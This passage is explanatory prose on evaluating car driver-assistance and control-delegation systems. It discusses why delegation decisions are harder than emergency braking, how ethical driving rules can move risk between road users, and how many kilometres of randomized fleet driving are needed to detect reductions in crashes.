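Emergency braking is also a much simpler task. It requires measuring the distance to an obstacle and how fast the gap is closing, and it lasts about a second. A delegation system has to assess whether the driver is fit to drive, which is harder to measure, and its decision may last for minutes. If the decision is wrong, the less capable party drives throughout. Drivers may also pay less attention if they expect the car to take over.

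An ontology of driver profiles is less directly connected to crashes. Making a warning larger helps only if the driver would otherwise have missed it, notices it now and still has time to brake. Ethical rules raise a different problem because they may move risk from one person to another. A car that crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room makes the cyclist safer but may endanger an oncoming motorcyclist. A count of the car's own crashes could miss a motorcyclist who swerved off the road to avoid the car.

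At the 1.55 crashes per million km in the example above, a road test of such a system would need about 230 million km of driving with it and another 230 million km without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in crashes. BMW's 1.3 million cars in Europe cover that combined distance in about nine days, judging by the intervention figures it published, so a large manufacturer could run the test quickly by switching a function on in a randomly chosen half of its cars.

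A system that acts only when drivers are drowsy might prevent just 2% of all crashes. To detect that effect, a trial would need about 25 billion km of driving in each group, or more than two and a half years of driving by BMW's whole European fleet. A trial that counted only crashes caused by drowsiness would need far less, but police officers who arrive after a crash often can't tell whether the driver had been falling asleep.
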